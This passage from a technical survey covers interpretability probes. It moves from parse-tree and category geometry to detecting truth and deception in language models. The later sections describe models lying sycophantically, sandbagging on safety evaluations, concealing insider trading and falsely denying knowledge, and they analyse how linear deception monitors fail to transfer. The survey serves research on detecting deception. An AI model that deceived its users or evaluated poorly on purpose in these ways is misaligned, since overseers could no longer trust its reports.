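An intervention along the shape also needs a control of the same size that moves off the shape. The clock-time shifts around the weekday ring were small but systematic, so the model might still have used them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model completes with an hour. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, and a random movement of the same length changed it by less than 0.03. Moving it the same distance along the off-ring direction that separates late from early times made the prediction 1.1 hours later, or 1.8 hours earlier when they reversed the movement.

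## Hierarchies, categories and trees

Much of what language models deal with is hierarchical. In "Maria gave him books", the other three words depend on the verb "gave". Categories also nest, since a dog is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal. Before looking for a tree in a model's activations, an analyst must decide what geometric pattern would count as a branch.

### Parse trees as squared distances

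Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for grammar in distances. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the tree distance d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j. Their structural probe is a matrix B, which they trained on sentences with known trees so that, as nearly as possible,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = d(i, j)

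for every pair of words. To recover the tree of a new sentence, they join up its words with the shortest possible set of links.

The square is necessary. "Gave" is one link from each of the other words in the example, and those three are two links from one another. With ordinary distances, "gave" would have to lie exactly halfway between "Maria" and "him", and also exactly halfway between "Maria" and "books". That would force "him" and "books" onto the same point. With squared distances, these positions work:

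- gave: (0, 0, 0)
- Maria: (1, 0, 0)
- him: (0, 1, 0)
- books: (0, 0, 1)

Each dependent is at a squared distance of 1 from "gave" and 1 + 1 = 2 from the other dependents. If the sentence becomes "Maria gave him old books", "old" goes on a fourth axis at (0, 0, 1, 1), and its squared distance from "Maria" is 3, which is again the number of links between them. The probe therefore assumes that every link is a step of equal length at right angles to all the others. An exact fit needs one dimension per link, or 29 for a 30-word sentence.

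In BERT-large, the structural probe recovered 82.5% of the links in English test sentences, while linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%. The probe recovered 59.8% on word vectors passed through an untrained network, a comparison that serves much the same purpose as a control task.

### Curved distances and labelled links

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) replaces the squared distance with a kernel, which measures distance as if the points had first gone through a non-linear map. The kernel that worked best turns the linear probe's squared distance s into

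2 − 2 exp(−s / 2σ²)

where σ is a fixed width. The number of trained parameters stays the same. Tree recovery improved in all six languages they tried, and White and colleagues concluded that the model encodes part of syntax non-linearly.

The formula gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. The new distance increases with s, so for any matrix B, both probes rank word pairs identically and recover the same tree. The matrix that the kernel probe learned would therefore do just as well in the original probe. The kernel seems to have improved the training, perhaps because the curve flattens out and long distances matter less.

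*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the probe's flat space with a hyperbolic one. In hyperbolic space, the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with its depth, so a tree fits into very few dimensions without squaring distances. If "gave" is at the centre of a hyperbolic plane and its three dependents are 5 units out in evenly spaced directions, the dependents are 9.71 units from each other, close to the 10 units of a path through the centre. On a flat plane they would be 8.66 units apart.

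A hyperbolic probe recovered BERT's parse trees better than Euclidean probes did. However, BERT's activations are ordinary vectors, and the probe has to map them into hyperbolic space, so some of the improvement may come from the probe's extra flexibility.

A distance is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot show which of two words depends on the other, or whether a noun is a verb's subject or its object. Diego-Simón, D'Ascoli and colleagues (2024) therefore added angles in *A Polar Coordinate System Represents Syntax in Large Language Models*. Their polar probe is still a linear map, but it also requires links of the same grammatical type to point the same way in every sentence. For example, the step from "gave" to its subject, "Maria", would point in the same direction as the step from any other verb to its subject.

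The polar probe recovered both the type and the direction of links, and nearly doubled the structural probe's score. Part of that gain is automatic, because the structural probe uses only distances, which don't encode type or direction. The polar probe's two requirements, that distances match the number of links between words and that links of the same type point the same way, can conflict. In "big old house", both adjectives modify the noun in the same way, so identical directions would put "big" and "old" on the same point, although they are two links apart.

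### Categories as vectors

Distances can reveal hierarchies of concepts too. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites a study in which linear maps of activations recovered distances in WordNet, a database that groups English words under more general ones. But again, the distance between two concepts doesn't show which one includes the other.

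Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry that does. They worked with the vectors γ(y) that a model uses to score each possible next token y. They first whitened these vectors, which means centring them and rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

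They then asked what a vector ℓ for the concept "animal" would have to do. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour "dog" over "cat", or "table" over "chair". Adding ℓ changes the log-odds between two words by

ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

All animal words must have the same projection onto ℓ, and all non-animal words must share another value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ equal to the animals' projection. This makes the concept a vector with a definite length, so one can add and subtract concepts.

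In a simple case, the vectors could be (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird. Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. The theory requires this right angle because moving a representation towards "animal" should not favour mammals over other animals. A category becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one concept at each corner, so {mammal, bird, fish} is a triangle perpendicular to the animal vector.

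Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each covering at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words, looking for a direction along which those words have similar projections. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members of most concepts averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that the vectors of words in a WordNet concept share a component.

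The cosine between child-minus-parent and parent was also close to 0, as predicted, both in Gemma-2B and in Llama-3-8B. Without whitening, it was not.

A further test is weaker than it looks. Adding the plant-to-animal direction changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. This change is a dot product of known vectors and is the same for every text, so it can be computed without running the model. Park and colleagues had also estimated the directions from the same words. And the mammal–reptile changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual pairs did shift even though the average was small.

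### Random vectors that pass the same test

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles appear almost everywhere. They repeated the plots with nonsense categories (one included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and with random token vectors from an untrained model, and the results looked much the same. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, and whitening pushes token vectors further towards right angles.

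Even the relation between parent and child can hold for made-up concepts. Golechha and colleagues imagine six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". The average vectors are

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Both lant · blegg and blegg · blegg equal 1/3, so lant minus blegg is perpendicular to blegg. The published example adds the token vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this relation. With averaging, the relation depends only on whether the parent's words include the child's.

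Averaging gives an even simpler reason to expect zeros. If several child concepts divide up a parent's words, the parent's average vector is the weighted average of the children's. The dot products of child-minus-parent with parent, averaged with the same weights, then come to exactly zero whatever the vectors are, so only the scatter of individual children around zero is informative. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator than the average, but they describe the two as similar.

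They did include controls. When they replaced the parent with a random concept, the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that this was almost bound to happen. If child c and parent p are unrelated, c · p is close to zero, so

(c − p) · p ≈ −‖p‖²

If the vectors have equal length, the cosine is −0.71. The random parent therefore fails because it is unrelated to the child, and its failure provides little evidence about hierarchy.

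Shuffling the token vectors was more revealing. At first the cosine stayed near zero, which confirms that overlapping word lists are enough to produce this result. Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's sample no longer lay entirely inside its parent's. The real vectors still gave a cosine near zero, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. The expected value is −0.24 for averages of random vectors when the child has half as many words as its parent.

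This is the best reply to the objection, because the real vectors behave differently from random ones. Golechha and colleagues report no such test for their nonsense categories. The plots they reproduced could not have settled the matter either. As a reader of their post commented, the mammal words were used to help define the animal direction, so they had to fall on the animal side of the plot.

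A stricter control would estimate the child and the parent from separate sets of words. Random vectors would then give about −0.58 for a child half its parent's size, while a real hierarchy should give a value close to zero. The analyst should also run the same procedure on nested nonsense categories of the same sizes and compare both the average and the scatter.

To test for hierarchy and not just similarity, the analyst should also try incorrect parent-child pairs. In the simple coordinates above, treating "bird" as the parent of "mammal" gives −0.5, and swapping "animal" and "mammal" gives −0.71.

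### Where the right angles come from

The geometry could be real and still not be a special code for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart explain it by word statistics, using the same measure of co-occurrence that predicted the circle of months. They found that this measure falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words. For a small tree of organisms, with plants and animals at the first split, they fitted

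f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

They proved that word vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches before fine ones. The formula gives each split an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the split accounts for. In the organism tree, the eigenvalue is 2.71 for the split between plants and animals, and 1.80 each for the splits between birds and fish and between flowers and trees.

Gemma-2B's token vectors matched the predicted pattern much better than shuffled ones did. Vectors built from the formula alone also nearly passed the right-angle test. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their result is also evidence that the pattern isn't just what random vectors produce.

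The right angles do not appear in other settings. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) averaged activations over texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts. Mathematics suits the test because inclusion is exact, as in the rule that every metric space is a topological space. Concepts close together in the hierarchy had similar vectors, but the vectors did not indicate which concept included the other. Even with Park and colleagues' estimator, the difference between the child and parent vectors was not perpendicular to the parent vector.

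The models did represent inclusion, however. A probe on their activations could be used to tell whether an object, such as a particular group, was an instance of a given structure. Gangloff could also do this with a different kind of average, taken over questions about objects at the token naming the object, minus the average for objects that were not instances. An analyst who used only the original averages would have missed the hierarchy because of which texts and tokens were averaged, even though a linear method could find it.

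In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues' theory does not cover. They fitted linear maps from a child concept's activation in an earlier layer to its parent concept's activation in a later one, such as from "Tokyo" to "Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

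Across five domains in Llama-3.1-8B, the method identified the right parent 75% of the time. Steering from one parent to another succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions. Each domain had its own subspace, so a probe that assumed a single "is part of" direction for places, people and organisms would probably have done badly.

Finding a hierarchy did not guarantee that the model used it. For organisms in Qwen3-14B, Sakata and colleagues identified the parent 80% of the time but could steer the model in only 12% of cases.

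It is also unclear whether whitening gives the right way to measure angles. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whitened directions for matching activations between languages in 17 models and found no measurable benefit. The linear representation hypothesis itself does not require features to be at right angles. Garg and colleagues proved that different features can have almost the same direction and still be linearly readable, unless one also restricts the vectors' lengths.

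Without whitening, the directions for related concepts often partly align. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from middle-layer activations in two Llama models. The angles between the axes closely followed the correlations between people's ratings of 360 words on the same scales. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes had been perpendicular, three dimensions would have accounted for about 9%.

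When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one axis, the model's ratings of that word on other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes.

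## Truth and deception

The hard part of probing for truth is deciding what to label, although truth looks like an easier target than a hierarchy because most statements are simply true or false. A language model can say something false because it has the fact wrong, or say something it represents as false without deceiving anyone. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give the example of a user who asks for an incorrect answer and is told that Paris is in Egypt. A model can also intend to deceive while saying only true things, by leaving out what matters.

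An analyst can use an encyclopedia to label statements as true or false. Labelling which statements the model represents as false takes separate evidence, such as the model's answer to the same question in a neutral setting. Deceptive intent is even harder to label, and many studies create it by instructing the model to deceive.

### One direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark used only simple statements that their models almost certainly got right, so that the false statements would also be the ones the models represented as false. The statements covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. The models were the versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

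They first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation, moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". In the two larger models, activations at this position separated clearly into true and false statements along the two directions of greatest variation. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

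A probe like this might only be detecting plausible text. To test that, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of text that states no facts. These probes did worse than chance on some negated statements, where a plausible statement can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70B model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

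They then steered the 13B model and tested the effect on statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model judges false statements as it normally judges true ones, or the reverse. When learned from statements about cities, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 for making false statements look true and 0.90 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. But the difference in means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so successful steering there does not show that a direction represents truth.

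### How negation breaks the single direction

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) investigated why truth probes often fail on statements containing "not". They found that models represent truth in a plane. One direction, t_G, tracks truth in general, while the other, t_P, tracks truth in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones.

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

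h = τ t_G + τp t_P

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P, because the two parts always occur together. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.5.

| Statement | True? | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | Yes | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | No | −3.25 | −1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | No | 1.25 | −1 |
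| Paris is not the capital of Germany | Yes | −1.25 | 1 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

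The product τp is +1 whenever the city and the country match, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a feature such as "close association" might explain why their negated datasets separated along different directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2: one for truth, one for the truth of the statement without its "not", and one for whether the "not" is present. Truth is an exclusive or of the last two, so a linear probe can read it only because the network has already computed it.

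The single direction therefore failed because its training data were unrepresentative. Truth and association coincide in affirmative statements, so no probe family can separate them from those statements alone. Once the data include negated statements, an ordinary linear probe can find t_G. Describing how activations vary with truth requires the plane, but a lie detector needs only one direction within it.

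Bürger and colleagues built a detector that estimates the two directions explicitly. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was 95% accurate on scenarios in which the model itself generates lies, compared with 79% (± 8 points) for logistic regression. Bürger acknowledges that t_G may be a combination of other features, in which case it could fail on new kinds of text.

The plane is not equally visible in every layer. If t_G has length g and t_P has length q, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine similarity of

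(g² − q²) / (g² + q²)

They point in opposite directions when association dominates, are perpendicular when the two lengths are equal, and line up when general truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence from early to late layers of the 13B model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found it in Llama-3.1-8B too. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers t_G became dominant, and probes trained on affirmative statements began to work on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a stage in the model's processing. An analyst who probed only layer 7 would have reported that the model represents association instead of truth, and one who probed only a later layer might have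 missed the plane.

The wording of the prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained on easier statements also did poorly on harder ones. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city claims scored 0.82. The information was linearly readable, but along a direction that training on the easier task had not found.

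Vicidomini's study also shows how easily an analyst can see a two-dimensional shape where a line is enough. An earlier version of the work treated truth as a rotation in a plane, with false statements at a different angle from true ones, but Vicidomini retracted the idea. A point that moves from +1 to −1 along a straight line also changes its angle by 180 degrees, and the angle predicted truth slightly worse than the position on the line did (0.928 against 0.938).

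The study's remaining claim about dimensions has a similar weakness. Vicidomini suggests that truth needs more dimensions when the material is varied or the model knows less, because the label-free method's single direction scored 0.638 on a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, while a full linear probe scored 0.841. But a linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, so the gap shows only that logistic regression chose a better direction than the label-free method did.

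### From false statements to deceptive intent

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intent to deceive. Their method, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, resembles the one Bajwa and Poesio used. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then gives an unfinished factual statement. Logistic regression learns to tell from the activations on that statement which instruction came before it. The statement stops before the word that would make it true or false, as in "The blue whale is the" without "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot succeed by detecting whether the statement is true.

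Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B in much richer situations, including one where the model conceals that it has traded on inside information and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests of this kind. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression separated deceptive replies from unrelated conversations better than difference in means and sparse autoencoder units did, but that the methods performed more similarly at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

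This transfer is impressive because the training data contain no goals, no victims and nothing to hide. However, Natarajan and colleagues point out that such probes also flag fiction, role-play and some honest replies. Both training instructions begin with "pretend", and no example shows a model deciding to deceive without being told to. The probe may be detecting a broader property that deception shares with storytelling.

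The result also depends on the model. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, it scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2025 the evidence seemed contradictory. Some probes trained on one-line facts transferred to insider trading, while Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argued that different tasks have unrelated truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both can be right because a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in a single domain, and others in between.

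They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** judgements about whether an action is wrong.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a note from a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model had first answered A but switched to D when the user preferred D, they labelled the second reply a lie. In the matching honest example, the question and user were the same, but the user preferred A and the model answered A.

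In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another and to most existing tests of deception, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. But a single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe for it.

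The labels may explain part of the failure. An honest person with no strong view might also defer to a professor of physics, and if the model's belief changes along with its answer, the new answer is not a lie. Consistent with this, the model switched less often when it was more confident. Ying and colleagues kept only confident answers, or only correct ones, and got similar results both ways. This makes uncertainty alone a less likely explanation, but the model may still have been persuaded. It is even more debatable to label a true statement a lie because the user asked for a dishonest character, and a detector of false statements should fail on that dataset.

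### What failed transfer can and cannot show

Two domains can share a direction even when probes fail to transfer between them. In the Berlin example, if t_G and t_P have equal length, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives every negated statement a score of zero, and a probe trained on negated statements does the same to affirmative ones, so transfer is at chance both ways. Yet t_G perfectly separates true from false statements in both groups. Each probe missed it because its training data did not distinguish t_G from a mixture of t_G and something else.

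The same example limits what the successful joint probe shows. If t_G and t_P have equal lengths, the truth directions for the two groups, t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, are perpendicular, and t_G is half their sum. The same activations can equally be described as containing two unrelated truth directions that the analyst added together. A joint probe can therefore work even if the model has no general concept of truth, as long as the separate directions do not conflict too much. Ying and colleagues allow for this possibility in their discussion and define truth directions by what a probe can read, not by what the model uses.

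Ying and colleagues looked for the rest of the spectrum with iterative null-space projection, in which an analyst trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another on what remains, and repeats. They first did this with data from all domains. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing several general directions and others shared by some of the domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance elsewhere, which is good evidence that narrow directions exist too.

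Training a model as a chat assistant seems to move sycophancy away from the other kinds of truth in the model's representations. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and its 70B counterpart, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, though, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it depends partly on how the analyst trains the probe.

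### Comparing probes by Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Papers that report unrelated truth directions often rely on the ordinary cosine between probe vectors. In Ying and colleagues' data, this cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where probes transferred almost perfectly. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine.

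Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and the probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, which reflects the fact that they rank examples almost identically. Stretching an axis does not change the Mahalanobis cosine, so it avoids the dependence on units that Yao and colleagues criticised.

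Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the test dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two predicted the first probe's AUROC on that dataset with an R-squared of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The formula helps explain this result. The quantity w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between those scores on the same examples. If probe B ranks the examples in its own dataset almost perfectly, a probe whose scores closely follow B's must rank them well too.

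Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is also nearly a straight line. Let s be the distance between the two class averages along a probe's direction, in standard deviations. If the scores are bell-shaped and the classes are balanced and well separated by the best probe, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

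where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An s of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and an s of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other nearly cancels the bends. In further tests on other models, layers and subjects, R-squared stayed above 0.93, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. With difference-in-means probes the fit was worse, at 0.79.

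The measure is useful for diagnosis, but it cannot predict transfer to a kind of deception that nobody has labelled, because computing it requires a probe trained on that kind. A cosine near zero between two truth probes is weak evidence that a model has separate concepts of truth, unless the analyst has accounted for how the activations vary.

### Steering along general and specific directions

Since a joint direction may be the analyst's own sum, Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses it. They steered the model on 1,024 factual questions and measured

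log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05. The directions had the most effect when the model already favoured the correct answer and almost none when it favoured the wrong one, so they adjusted its confidence without correcting its mistakes. The test also suits directions learned from factual statements, as Ying and colleagues point out, while the general direction mixes in sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the model uses the general direction to choose true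 answers, and little evidence about whether that direction affects lying.

### Seven probes on Liars' Bench

If lies had a curved representation, a more flexible probe might transfer where a linear one fails. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters. They trained probes on general examples of honest and deceptive replies, including fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models. In these datasets the model:

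- tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human;
- denies knowing the user's gender, which it has learned but must keep secret;
- picks wrong answers to questions about biological or computer security in a harmful context; or
- falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

The table gives AUROC a fifth of the way through the model and then two-thirds of the way through. The average covers both depths.

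| Dataset | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Truth–polarity plane | Difference in means | Null-space projection | Follow-up question | Follow-up question, trained within each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
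| Wrong choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The averages near 0.5 combine very different results. Logistic regression detected convincing lies fairly well, but on denials of dangerous knowledge it almost always ranked honest replies as more deceptive than false ones. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is inverted in that dataset. A simpler explanation is that the probe relies on something that usually accompanies lying but accompanies honesty in this dataset, as association did in the negated statements. The probe may score a false denial of dangerous knowledge as it would an ordinary, cautious refusal.

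Adding curvature did not fix the poor transfer. The quadratic probe averaged 0.42, below the linear probe's 0.47. The plane's lead of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful, particularly since Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests. On Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe scored slightly higher than the linear probe (0.54 against 0.49), but 0.54 is still close to guessing.

The last column suggests that the training data matter more than the probe's shape, since a linear probe reached 0.93 when it trained on half of each dataset and predicted the other half. Comparing this score with 0.47 mixes a change of training data with a change of activations, because for the 0.93 probe the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and took the activation at the end. The fairer comparison is with the other follow-up probe, which used the same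 kind of activation but trained on the general examples. It averaged 0.41, so the training data alone can account for a gap of this size.

Natarajan and colleagues provide similar evidence without the follow-up question. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. The usual probe, trained on the honest and deceptive instructions, averaged 0.689. Curvature cannot explain that gap either, since both kinds of probe are linear.

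Neither result shows that the within-dataset probes found deception. A probe trained on secrets about gender could succeed by recognising denials, which are visible in the text. The Liars' Bench results also don't rule out curvature altogether. Moustafa and colleagues did not train a quadratic probe within each dataset, and the linear probe left room for improvement on wrong choices. They also trained on only 1,000 of the supplementary examples, which is few for a quadratic probe.

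Adding variety to the training data was not enough by itself. The full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four tests. Ying and colleagues trained their successful joint probe on examples from every domain on which they tested it, which would not be possible for a monitor meant to detect unforeseen lies.

### Matching the probe to the lie

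Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which of the analyst's choices most affect performance. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

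They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent and not content. However, these percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The instructions covered many kinds of deception, but every set of statements consisted of simple facts, and the Gemma probes used only three layers. The 2.5% does not mean that training data hardly matter, especially since the instructions are part of those data.

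Natarajan and colleagues took the next step of training a separate probe for each kind of lie. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the test results, which inflates the figure.

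A fairer test fixed the matching probe in advance and evaluated it on new examples of each kind of lie. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the usual probe for 12. Knowing the kind of lie in advance therefore helps, but not reliably. Many of the probes also gave similar scores, so the 16 labels probably do not correspond to 16 separate features.

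The largest improvement came on a dataset of prompts that pressure models to lie. The usual probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model is told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The usual probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe for overt lies did not.

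Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the usual probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It may also be responding to the instruction to downplay information, regardless of what the model then says. That error would be unsurprising in a probe whose training labels recorded only which instruction the model received.

### Counting deception directions

If different lies need different probes, a model may have several deception directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted them with iterative null-space projection. They had models argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, trained a probe to tell the arguments apart, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and a 7B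 reasoning model from DeepSeek.

These counts depend heavily on the method. Removing the difference in means gives the two classes the same average, which leaves nothing for a linear probe to use, at least on the data used to compute the averages. Every binary concept therefore needs only one direction by this method. Logistic regression needs more because it gives less weight to directions in which the classes overlap, so removing the direction it finds leaves some of the difference in means.

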